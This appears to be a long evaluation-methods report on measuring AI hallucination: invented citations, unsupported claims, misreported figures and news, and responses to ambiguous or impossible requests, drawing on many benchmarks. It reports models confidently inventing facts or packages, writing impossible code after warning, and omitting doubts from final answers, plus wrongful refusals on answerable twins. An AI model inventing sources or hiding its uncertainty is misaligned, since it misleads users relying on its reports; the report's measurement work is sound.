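The papers that models cite correctly are mostly famous. In Naser's audit, the median paper among confirmed citations had been cited about 360 to 1,130 times, depending on the model, while the typical paper in those fields has 50 to 100 citations. A model that can choose its own examples will choose papers it has seen often, but it has less choice when writing a memo on a narrow question.

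Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, measured the effect of fame directly. They chose 9,108 papers from eight scientific fields, grouped them by citation count, and asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name each paper's authors from its title and year. The error rate for a paper is the number of invented and omitted names divided by the number of different names in the true list and the model's list combined. If the true authors are Chen, Okafor and Silva, and the model answers Chen, Silva and Novak, two of the four names are errors and the rate is 50%.

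For papers with two or fewer citations, all three models had error rates above 98%. For papers with more than 4,096, the rates fell to 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The odds of an error fell by about 35% with each doubling of a paper's citations, after allowing for its field, year, title length and number of authors. At that pace, an error rate of 90% for papers with 16 citations would fall to about 40% for papers with 1,024.

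The models had no option to decline, so these rates overstate how often an assistant with that option would invent names. The share of named authors who were invented followed the same pattern, so omissions don't explain the result.

The errors also had patterns that a checker can use. When GPT-4o got at least one author right, it missed the first author 42% of the time and the tenth 71% of the time, so checking only the first name would overlook many errors. It also tended to add names to short author lists, giving an average of 2.5 names for single-author papers, of which 2.3 were invented.

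GPT-4o recognized authors much better than it recalled them. When Zhong and colleagues offered it four author lists for each paper, it scored 79% even on papers with no more than two citations, on a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect. It may have done this partly by ruling out unlikely names, since its score fell when one of the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the first author, though it stayed well above chance. A search tool that gives the model the right record should prevent many of these errors.

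Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall error rate, but all three models did worse on roughly the same papers and fields. A test made up of famous papers would therefore make every model look more accurate than it will be in use. In Zhong and colleagues' full collection of 1.9 million papers, 79% had fewer than 33 citations. The institute can look up the citation counts of papers in its old memos and choose test topics with a similar mix. The rate of invented references can also depend on how well known the topic is. Naser describes an earlier test by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depressive disorder but 28–29% on less visible conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

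### Real sources that do not support the claim

Unlike these studies, HalluHard checked whether a real paper supported the claim attached to it. It has 250 opening questions each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on coding. After the model answers, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Outside coding, the instructions require a citation for each factual claim. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30.

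A reference fails if even one detail is wrong, such as a year or page number, and the judge model is not allowed to correct an obvious typing error. HalluHard therefore doesn't separate invented sources from real ones with wrong details. A claim counts as hallucinated if either the reference or the content fails. The table shows some of the results.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, with search | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
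|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% | 46.0% | 55.7% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% | 31.7% | 74.6% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% | 61.9% | 76.8% |

Without search, GPT-5.2-thinking made fewer errors than Claude Opus 4.5 in law, research and medicine, and more in coding. With search, the order reversed in all four subjects. The gap in law is small enough to be chance, but the other three aren't. The coding gap also appeared in all four programming languages tested, including Python, where Opus had errors in 22% of replies and GPT-5.2 in 11%. The coding rates are therefore a better guide for a software team than the average.

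The average also mixes two units. In law, research and medicine, the rate is the share of claims that are wrong. In coding, it is the share of replies that contain at least one command to install a nonexistent package, import of something nonexistent, or call to an invented function or option. Invented function calls were the most common of these errors. Comparing 15.8% of replies with 52.6% of claims understates how much better the coding result is. If errors were independent, a 52.6% error rate per claim would mean that 98% of replies with five research claims contained at least one error. Without coding, the averages with search are 30.6% for Opus and 45.7% for GPT-5.2, a gap of 15 points instead of eight.

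Reasoning effort and the position of a reply in the conversation also affected the results. In law, GPT-5.2's rate was 46% with no reasoning and 26% at high effort, while Opus's stayed at about 45% whatever the effort. Errors became more common in later replies in the three subjects with citations, but less common in coding, probably because the follow-up questions there were narrower. A test with one question per conversation would not show either trend.

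For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report reference and content failures separately. A claim counts as wrong if either part fails, so subtracting the reference failure rate from the overall rate gives the share of claims that had a sound reference but went beyond what the source supports. The last two columns below come from that calculation.

| Research questions | Reference failed | Content failed | Sound reference, unsupported claim | Unsupported, of claims with a sound reference |
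|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 23% | 24% |

Search reduced reference failures to about 7% for both models. But the share of all claims with a sound reference that did not support them barely fell with GPT-5.2, from 47% to 46%, while with Opus it fell by half. These errors are harder to catch than reference failures, because a reader who looks up the reference will find a real paper.

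The difference may come more from the search tools and the choice of sources than from how carefully each model reads. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. Claude cited more encyclopedia-style pages and GPT-5.2 found more research papers, so GPT-5.2 may often have been describing papers it could not read in full. The institute's assistant will have the text of each paper in its library, which could narrow the difference. The 24% and 49% rates are therefore a reason to test for unsupported claims, but only a weak reason to prefer Claude.

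Most of HalluHard's legal questions come from an earlier study, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which tested leading AI legal research tools. Each tool is a finished product that combines a model with a collection of legal documents, a search system and the company's own instructions. The products will have changed since then, but a law firm that plans to buy a research tool should still test in the same way, by profiling the whole tool rather than the model inside it.

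The split also helps the institute decide where to spend its graders' time. It would need about 27,000 independent claims per model to tell reference failure rates of 6.4% and 7.0% apart, and the difference would hardly matter. Only about 55 claims per model, each from a different memo, would be enough to distinguish unsupported-claim rates of 24% and 49%. At five minutes a claim, one person could check both models in just over nine hours. A program can check every reference in the same memos against the catalogues, and a person can search for the few it doesn't find.

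## Measuring wrong numbers and misreported documents

A memo can cite the right paper but misreport a number from it. Many wrong numbers have the right digits with the wrong year or unit attached, so a grader who only compares digits with the source will miss them.

### Five ways to get a number wrong

Suppose a newsroom asks a model about Harbour Tools, an invented company. A table in the company's annual report gives figures in thousands of dollars: revenue of 482,600 for 2025 and 451,300 for 2024, and an operating profit of 38,100 for 2025. The report's text mentions "about 2,000" employees.

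| Error | Wrong answer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misremembered | Without the report, the model puts 2025 revenue at $460 million | Supply the report |
| Copied from the wrong place | Revenue in 2025 was $451.3 million | Check the row and column headings |
| Changed in unit or scale | Revenue in 2025 was $482,600 | Check the unit printed above the table |
| Miscalculated | Revenue grew by 6.5% (it grew by 6.9%) | Use a fixed spreadsheet formula |
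| Too precise | The company has 2,014 employees | Tell the model to copy rounded figures as printed |

The miscalculation is a reasoning error, because the model had both revenues right but divided the increase by the 2025 figure instead of the 2024 one. The other four errors are hallucinations. The first is a factuality error, and the rest are faithfulness errors. A miscalculated figure misleads the reader just as much as a hallucinated one, so the profile should count it too. It should have its own column, because a bad formula can be fixed in a spreadsheet, while a figure copied from the wrong year has to be checked against the source.

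*Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark built on company filings, has similar categories for precision, units, time periods and calculations. It adds a category for answers that give the wrong measure, such as profit instead of revenue.

*FinChain* (2025) tested six models on the same 200 financial calculations and found that the mix of hallucinations and unit or precision errors varied widely between them. GPT-5-mini made a precision error when it rounded 175.5 credits down to 175 before multiplying by $2.03, which made the total about a dollar too low. Finance-Qwen hallucinated when it assumed that a company had 500 million shares, which nothing in the question supported, and calculated the company's value from that. One model hallucinated in 34 of its 200 answers, and none of the others did so in more than three. The model that hallucinated most made only four unit or precision errors, while a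 model with a single hallucination made 12.

### Rules for grading a figure

The grader can check each figure against five rules, in this order, and record the first one it breaks:

1. **Source.** The digits appear in the cited document. If the model calculated the figure, its inputs appear there.
2. **Quantity.** The row and the company match the claim.
3. **Date.** The period matches exactly. A financial year that ends in June is not the calendar year.
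4. **Unit.** The currency and scale match, and the answer doesn't confuse percentages with percentage points.
5. **Value.** The figure equals the true one, rounded to as many digits as the model gave.

Under the last rule, "$483 million" is correct for Harbour Tools and "$482 million" is not. If the model writes "about", the tester can allow a wider margin, such as 5%.

A percentage margin for every figure would accept some serious errors, although it would be simpler. The 2024 revenue is 6.5% below the 2025 revenue, so a 10% margin would accept the wrong year's figure. Even a 1% margin would accept 2004 when the right year is 2024. It would also accept FinChain's rounding error, although the method was wrong.

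Calculated figures also need a check for excess precision, because rounded inputs can't support a precise result. If sales rose from "about $3 million" to "about $4 million", the first figure could be anywhere from $2.5 million to $3.5 million, and the second from $3.5 million to $4.5 million. Growth could then be anything from zero to 80%, so "33.3%" is far too precise.

Suppose the model writes, "Harbour Tools had revenue of $451.3 million in 2025, for an operating margin of 8.4%." The revenue figure passes the first two rules, because the digits are in the report and the row is revenue. It fails the third, because 451,300 is in the 2024 column. The grader records a wrong figure, with "wrong year" as the reason. A program that only searched the report for the digits would have missed this error. The margin is also wrong, since 38.1 divided by 482.6 is 7.9%, but the model divided correctly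 and only used the wrong revenue. The grader should count one error and note that it affected both figures.

### Copying from company filings

*Show Your Work* (2026) asked ten small open models for figures from filings with the SEC, the US securities regulator, along with a quotation as evidence. Of their 944 confident wrong answers, 57% had the right digits at the wrong scale or in the wrong unit, 30% came from another period or column of the right line, and 13% were for the wrong item. A program that checks only whether the quotation is genuine and contains the digits can't detect the first two groups, which make up 87% of the errors. To catch them, it would also have to compare the unit and the column heading.

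Scale errors were nearly twice as common as wrong periods, but they are often easier to notice. An editor will probably question a revenue figure of $482,600 for a large manufacturer, whereas last year's revenue given as this year's looks plausible. A newsroom with little time should therefore check the dates first.

Together, the models correctly answered 79% of questions about a filing's main statements for the current period, but only 46% of questions about business segments and 41% of questions about numbers in running text. The table shows the accuracy of six of the models.

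| Model | Current period | Prior period | Quarter or year to date | Segments | Numbers in text | Units and per-share items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94% | 93% | 96% | 71% | 58% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97% | 83% | 70% | 53% | 73% | 64% |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 96% | 83% | 83% | 55% | 42% | 67% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 92% | 72% | 86% | 68% | 38% | 58% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 93% | 65% | 78% | 62% | 41% | 53% |
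| Gemma-3-12B | 82% | 80% | 73% | 50% | 41% | 44% |

The model gpt-oss-20b was the best of the six on questions about the current period and numbers in text, but the worst on questions about quarters and the year to date. Someone who tested only annual figures would have chosen it, and might have used it for quarterly results. These models are far smaller than the ones on the institute's shortlist, so their accuracies won't apply to those, but the question types are worth copying.

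Training a model for finance can make it invent more figures. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), a base model invented currency amounts in 5.4% of 240 test samples. The rate was 82.5% after further training on financial material, and 90.8% for a version with added training in handling numbers. These results come from one base model, so they don't show how common the problem is, but a buyer should test the specialized version rather than rely on the base model's scores.

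### Dates, quantities and places from memory

When models have no document to copy from, their error rates depend heavily on the kind of fact. In *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) link facts in Wikidata, a public database, to the Wikipedia passages that state them. To test recall, they drew 2,000 of these facts, 500 each on dates, quantities, places, and relations between people or organizations. They turned each fact into a question, such as "When was Albert Einstein born?", and asked GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B to answer without any documents.

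GPT-4o answered 22.4% of the English questions wrongly, compared with 27.8% for Qwen. In the languages with the least material, the rates were 44.1% and 48.3%. Both models declined fewer than 3% of the questions overall, so these are error rates for models that usually guess when they don't know the answer. Both models are also old now.

Shen and colleagues break the results down by type of fact only for GPT-4o in English. It got 34.2% of dates wrong, 31.7% of relations, 16.5% of quantities and 12.8% of places. If the facts were spread evenly over the three groups of languages, each of these rates comes from about 167 questions and has a margin of five to seven points. Dates were then clearly harder than quantities, but the order of dates and relations could be chance. (The average of the four rates is 23.8%, not 22.4%, so the types may not have been quite equal in number.)

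A separate breakdown sorts the wrong answers by type of error. In 34%, a model confused one entity with another, often one with a similar name. In 28%, it substituted another date, such as a date of death for a date of birth, and in 24% it gave a wrong value with the right unit. The other 14% had no clear origin. Shen and colleagues don't report these shares separately for each model or language, so the shares can't go into a profile of GPT-4o.

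In the test by Deniz and colleagues, models made far more errors on numerical answers than on years, decades and historical periods, so the results as a whole do not show that dates are generally harder than quantities. The precision required probably explains much of the difference, since a full date of birth is harder to recall than a decade. Testers should therefore record how exact each answer had to be.

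No published study seems to have ranked the same models on both recalling figures and copying them, so it is unclear whether a model that recalls figures well also copies them well. *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (2025) tested recall by asking GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models for 197,011 revenue figures from 17,621 US-listed companies, covering 1980 to 2022. *Show Your Work* tested copying, but on other models. The filing results give some reason to expect different rankings, since the order of the models changed even between tables and running text. The newsroom can test its own shortlist for this by asking each model for each figure twice, once with the filing and once without, and scoring both answers against the same key.

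### Misreporting without a wrong fact

A model can also misreport a document while getting every name and number right. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested for such errors on a typical reporting project. They collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM five questions, ranging from very broad to very specific. NotebookLM is a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them. Each tool received 10, 100 or all 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100.

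Of the 40 responses, 12 contained at least one hallucination. Several included invented quotations, but most of the errors were of two other kinds. The model described documents in ways their text didn't support, such as calling an article "written for a general audience", and it stated opinions as fact without attributing them, such as a senator's view of TikTok's dangers.

Hallucinations appeared in 40% of responses from ChatGPT and Gemini each, and in 13% of those from NotebookLM. But NotebookLM's rate is based on two of 15 responses, which is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from 4% to 38%, so the difference could be chance. The errors were also clustered, with Gemini's six faulty responses averaging four hallucinations each, or about 24 of the study's 36. Because the study covered one topic and used one grader, it is better evidence that these errors exist than of how often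 they occur.

Lost attribution is easy to miss with the institute's category sheet, because the claim is in the source and may be true. The newsroom should add a row for answers that state as fact a claim the source attributes to someone. It should not count an error if the previous sentence names the speaker and the attribution clearly carries over. Checking only names and figures would catch few of these mistakes.

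### Four assistants on the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC, is one of the largest studies of misreported news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They called a problem significant if it would materially affect the aspect of the answer being graded, such as an inaccuracy that could mislead the reader.

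Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. The table gives the rates by assistant. All rows except the first were calculated from the study's raw counts.

| Significant problem | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Factual accuracy, apart from quotations | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Quotations (of answers with quotations) | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
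| Opinion presented as fact | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Opinions added in the broadcaster's name (of answers using its content) | 4% | 3% | 12% | 7% |
| Missing context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the worst total, yet the lowest rate of significant factual problems. Its total mostly reflects sourcing problems, such as giving no source or citing one that doesn't support the claim. A reader who needs to trace each statement had good reason to avoid Gemini, but the total is a poor measure of whether its statements were true. Copilot rarely misquoted anyone but most often left out necessary context. The smaller gaps between assistants are less certain than nearly 700 answers per assistant might suggest, because all the answers respond to the same 30 questions.

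Of the 464 answers with significant factual problems, 288 (62%) misreported the broadcaster's own content while citing it. The true share with faithfulness errors is probably higher, since assistants could also misreport other publishers.

Some of the remaining errors came from accurately repeating an old source. The study's companion, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), describes Copilot saying that NATO had 30 members. Copilot had copied the number from a 2023 article, but by 2025 there were 32. In another example, ChatGPT reported seven cases of bird flu in "the UK and Europe" when the figure covered only the UK. To catch such errors, the grader has to check what time and place the number covers, as well as whether it appears in the source.

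Answers had significant problems much more often when the number was still changing. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A newsroom's test set should therefore include figures that have changed recently, such as revised earnings.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the later one. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on that measure. The comparison is only a rough guide to progress, because the questions changed between the tests and the BBC switched from paid to free versions of three of the assistants.

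No direct successor seems to have appeared. In July 2026 the EBU was still relying on the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a separate study in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. That is higher than any accuracy figure in the EBU table, but it counts every factual error and covers only elections, so it doesn't show that assistants have become less accurate.

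## Measuring responses to ambiguous and impossible requests

Staff at the institute will sometimes send requests that are unclear or that no assistant could fulfill. A grader who only checks whether the answer's claims are true can miss what went wrong. A memo on measles in the country of Georgia may be accurate and still be useless to someone who meant the US state.

### Four kinds of problem request

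An ambiguous request has more than one reasonable meaning. A model asked for "the measles rate in Georgia" should ask which Georgia the user means, or say which one it has chosen.

An underspecified request is clear but lacks a detail that the answer depends on. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone and who asks how much to give. The model should ask for the dog's weight.

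Some requests contain a false premise. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), a test of 827 Arabic questions, includes "When did Saudi Arabia gain independence from colonial rule?" The right response is to point out that Saudi Arabia was never a colony.

An unanswerable request stays unanswerable however much detail the user adds. For example, no program can shrink every file without losing information. There are fewer short files than long ones, so some files would have to shrink to the same result. The model should explain why the request can't be met and, if possible, offer the closest alternative.

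The categories can overlap. For example, a request to use a nonexistent software package rests on a false premise and is also impossible to fulfill. The institute can sort such cases by whether the user next needs to choose a meaning, supply a detail, correct a belief or give up the request.

A model's overall error rate doesn't reliably predict how it handles these requests. In HalluScore, Llama 4 Maverick gave factually wrong answers to 58% of all questions and Qwen3 235B to 59%. On the 360 questions worded to mislead, many of them with false premises, Llama's rate was 71% and Qwen's was 54%. On the 308 questions about Arab culture, the order reversed, with Llama at 63% and Qwen at 77%. Alansari and Luqman chose many of the questions because at least three of the 17 models they tested had already answered them wrongly, which partly explains the high rates.

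### An answerable twin for each item

Each item needs a twin, a nearly identical request that does have a good answer, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. If the item asks for code that uses an invented package, its twin asks for the same code with a real package that does the same job. If the item is an ambiguous request for "the measles rate in Georgia", its twin is a request for "the measles rate in the US state of Georgia".

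A simple score is the share of problem requests that the model flags minus the share of twins that it flags. A model that refuses everything scores zero (100% − 100%), as does one that answers everything (0% − 0%). A model that flags 60% of the problem requests and 10% of the twins scores 50 points.

Kirichenko and colleagues made some of their pairs by removing the information before the final question in mathematics and science problems and matching each altered problem with its original. They report recall (the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstained) and precision (the share of its abstentions that were appropriate). Precision was generally high, so the models differed mainly in recall.

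### Programming requests that nobody can fulfill

Dasu and colleagues gave 17 open-weight models their 270 impossible programming requests and 91 solvable counterparts, in six languages. They count an error as a hallucination, rather than an ordinary bug, if even a perfect debugger could not fix the code without changing what it relies on. A loop that stops one step too early is therefore a bug, but importing a package that does not exist is a hallucination because the code cannot work while it relies on that package.

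Their taxonomy labels each hallucination in three ways.

| What the label records | Possible labels |
|---|---|
| The kind of truth violated | Absolute (it could never be true, such as a program that shrinks every file) or relative (false today, such as a package nobody has published yet) |
| How the error appears in the code | Syntactic (the code does not parse), semantic (it installs, imports or calls something nonexistent) or factual (it may run, but a comment, name or explanation makes a false claim) |
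| What the model did | Wrote the code with no warning, gave a warning and wrote it anyway, quietly solved a different task, or returned an empty or broken answer |

Overall, the models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. They gave sound answers to the other 15%, for instance by correcting a misspelled package name. The hallucination rate ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. Only one of the 1,547 answers to the solvable twins was a wrongful refusal. If refusals count as flags, MiniMax-M3 scores 60 points on the measure above and CodeLlama 7B scores three.

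But MiniMax-M3 also reached its output limit before answering on 28 of the 361 requests, eight of which were solvable. When Dasu and colleagues raised the limit eightfold, it finished 23 of the 28. A tester who counts only refusals on the twins would miss these failures to answer.

Larger models did much better on some kinds of request than on others. The table lists hallucination rates by model size, in billions of parameters (the values that training adjusts). The invented JavaScript and Rust packages in the last column are part of the "plausible inventions" group.

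| Model size | Impossible in theory | Plausible inventions | Invented JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14–32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

A large model has probably read many explanations of famous impossibility results, but its training text contains no statement that a particular package was never published. Some of the effect of size may come from compression, since only the models up to 32 billion parameters ran at reduced precision. The best check compares two models from one family, gpt-oss 20B and 120B, which both hallucinated on 46% of the impossible requests.

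The models were good at noticing requests that looked wrong. They accepted a misspelled version of a real package name 14% of the time, but an invented JavaScript package 94% of the time. Accepting invented names creates a security risk, because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to accept, and a programmer who follows the model's instructions will install it. Looking up the package catches the error only if no attacker has registered the name. It also misses most of the 43% of hallucinations that were factual, because most of that code uses only real packages.

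Hallucination rates also varied with wording. Requests that began "For our internal docs, write a short example" produced hallucinations 64% of the time, about 21 percentage points more than requests phrased as a casual or a learner's question. The interval for that gap is wide, from 8 to 34 points, and each request appeared in only one wording, so differences between the requests may explain part of the gap. A software team can measure the effect better by sending every request in each wording. If a ticketing system will turn tickets into instructions for the model, the test should use the wording of those instructions.

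In two-thirds of the hallucinations the model gave no warning, and in 19% it warned the user but wrote the code anyway. Those shares are rough, because the judge model's labels for behaviour matched people's 67% of the time. All 17 models are open-weight, so the rates may not apply to the closed models a buyer is considering. Each model answered each request only once, so the results don't show which errors would recur.

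### Invented items and obscure ones

Fan and colleagues compared invented items with real but little-known ones in a separate experiment with 350 short questions. Of these, 200 were about artworks and research papers. Half of the 200 named works that did not exist, and the others named real works by lesser-known artists in local galleries or papers with fewer than 50 citations. The question templates were the same, so only the kind of item changed. (The other 150 covered extremely obscure or invented facts in geography, history and science.)

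The models abstained more often when asked about invented papers and hallucinated more often when asked about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure paper leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to make a guess worthwhile, while an invented one usually leaves none. If so, a test that uses only invented names will make a model look better at admitting ignorance than it is. The institute should also ask about real papers that few people have cited.

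This finding seems to conflict with the 94% rate for invented JavaScript packages. A name such as "express-fastrouter" may look familiar because it is made of words found in many real package names. The type of request may also matter, since programmers tell the model to use the package, whereas Fan and colleagues asked questions about the item. The two studies also tested different models, which alone can make a large difference, as it did between GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B on the invented names used by Bang and colleagues.

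### Whether reasoning helps a model abstain

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, where reasoning training usually helps. When a problem lacked a necessary number, for example, the model would often make one up and carry on. Letting one of the models, s1.1, reason for longer made its answers more accurate but left abstention the same or worse.

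The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training causes this by rewarding definite, checkable answers.

Fan and colleagues found that the effect of reasoning on abstention depends on the model. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. The DeepSeek result agrees with AbstentionBench, where one of the two reasoning models was also from DeepSeek. AbstentionBench also reports mixed results from varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1.

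The studies also tested different abilities. Many AbstentionBench problems lack information that the user should have supplied, and a long chain of reasoning gives the model more chances to fill in the missing information itself. The questions from Fan and colleagues test whether a model recognizes the limits of its memory. A model could improve at one task and get worse at the other. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that reasoning makes models worse at abstaining, especially since the AbstentionBench models date from 2024 and early 2025.

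Changing a model's instructions is easier than changing the model. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt (a standing instruction) listing situations in which the model should not answer, both kinds of model abstained more, with little loss of precision. An institute that tries this should run the twins again to check that its own prompt doesn't cause needless refusals.

### Which models ask questions

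A model can recognize that a question is ambiguous and still not ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified well over half of the ambiguous ones. But when simply given the question, no model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The gap is smaller than it looks, because many models also labelled clear questions ambiguous. Models asked even less often when they were given retrieved passages, which the institute's assistant will always have.

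Newer models differ widely in how often they ask clarifying questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each did 100 sessions of underspecified office tasks with a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

Models that ask more questions don't always do better. *LHAW* (2026) measured how often models completed an underspecified software repair at least once in three attempts. Letting the models ask questions raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91% but left Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 79%. Sonnet did better when neither could ask, which a buyer could not learn from how often each model asked.

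Models also differ in which ambiguities they notice. In the first turn of *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's o3 handled ambiguous words better than GPT-4.1 (91% against 79%) but did much worse when the scope of the request was unclear (28% against 64%). If staff often leave out the country or the period, the institute should count those requests separately from other ambiguous ones.

In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user asks an ambiguous question with one meaning in mind, and the model may ask for clarification up to five times before it answers. The model earns one point for finding the right meaning. Because questions take up the user's time, it loses points for the length of its text and for unhelpful questions.

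| Model | Found the right meaning | Average number of questioning turns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning | 73% | 1.1 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 77% | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.44 |

Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning more often than GPT-4.1 but scored much lower because it needed nearly twice as many turns. The first column of figures is more useful for someone who would rather answer two questions than get a wrong memo. K2-V2, which almost never asked questions, found the right meaning only 39% of the time. Reasoning again had mixed effects, raising this success rate from 64% to 71% for Qwen 3.5 Flash but slightly lowering it for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Every question in the test was ambiguous, so the scores don't show how often a model would ask unnecessary questions when a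 request was clear.

The software around a model also affects how often it asks for clarification. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's tools and the information it sees. Each of the 48 tasks had one complete version and six with ambiguous or missing information. In one harness, NullClaw, the models asked for clarification in 27% of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 9–11% in the other three. Average rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, mainly because of NullClaw. A rate measured in one harness may therefore not apply in another.

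The ranking also changed. The two GPT-5.6 models did best with complete instructions but came fourth and fifth out of five when information was ambiguous or missing. But nobody replied to the models' questions in this test, so a model that stopped to ask usually left the task unfinished and scored nothing. Huang and colleagues estimate that if models that asked had received the full instructions, the success rate on tasks with a missing goal would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%.

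Missing restrictions were harder to notice than missing goals. When the instructions left out what the model was not allowed to do, it still finished 77.5% of the tasks, but none of them within all the intended limits. No model could have guessed every hidden rule, so this result reflects the instructions as much as the models. The result also means that a finished task is poor evidence that the model understood what the user wanted.

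In the test closest to the institute's own work, Wen, Dong and colleagues (*How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, 2026) studied agents that search for papers and write long reports with citations. They examined conversations in which three researchers had reworded their questions after seeing an answer. The details missing from the first wordings were mostly the question's scope, the correct technical terms, and preferences about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed or blurred the same kinds of detail in benchmark questions and gave the original and altered versions to two smaller research agents and to GPT-5.4 with search tools.

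The agents usually answered without any sign that they had noticed the missing information. Their reports covered less of what the original question asked for, especially when the scope or the technical terms were missing. For the two agents whose citations Wen and colleagues checked, the share of cited documents that supported the claims did not change significantly. A profile that counts only unsupported claims would therefore not show that the reports often answered the wrong question.

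In three of the four conditions, report quality fell further for agents that stated an assumption than for agents that noticed no gap. This doesn't mean that stating the assumption did harm, because agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious. Stating the assumption still lets the reader see and correct it.

### Scoring the replies

Different tests can grade the same reply in opposite ways. If a model says that a task is impossible and then writes the code, Dasu and colleagues count a hallucination, while the AbstentionBench definition of abstention includes communicating caveats. The institute should settle such cases before testing, and could use this scale:

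| Reply | Ambiguous | Underspecified | False premise or unanswerable | Answerable twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the point in doubt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Assumes openly and answers | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Assumes silently and answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Refuses | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model earns the points in the last column only if its answer is correct. A reply such as "I can't give a dose without the dog's weight" counts as asking, because it tells the user what to supply. When the premise is false or the task is impossible, a question or refusal earns the point only if it makes the problem clear. An openly stated assumption earns half a point on an underspecified request, because the user can check it but may act on the answer without checking.

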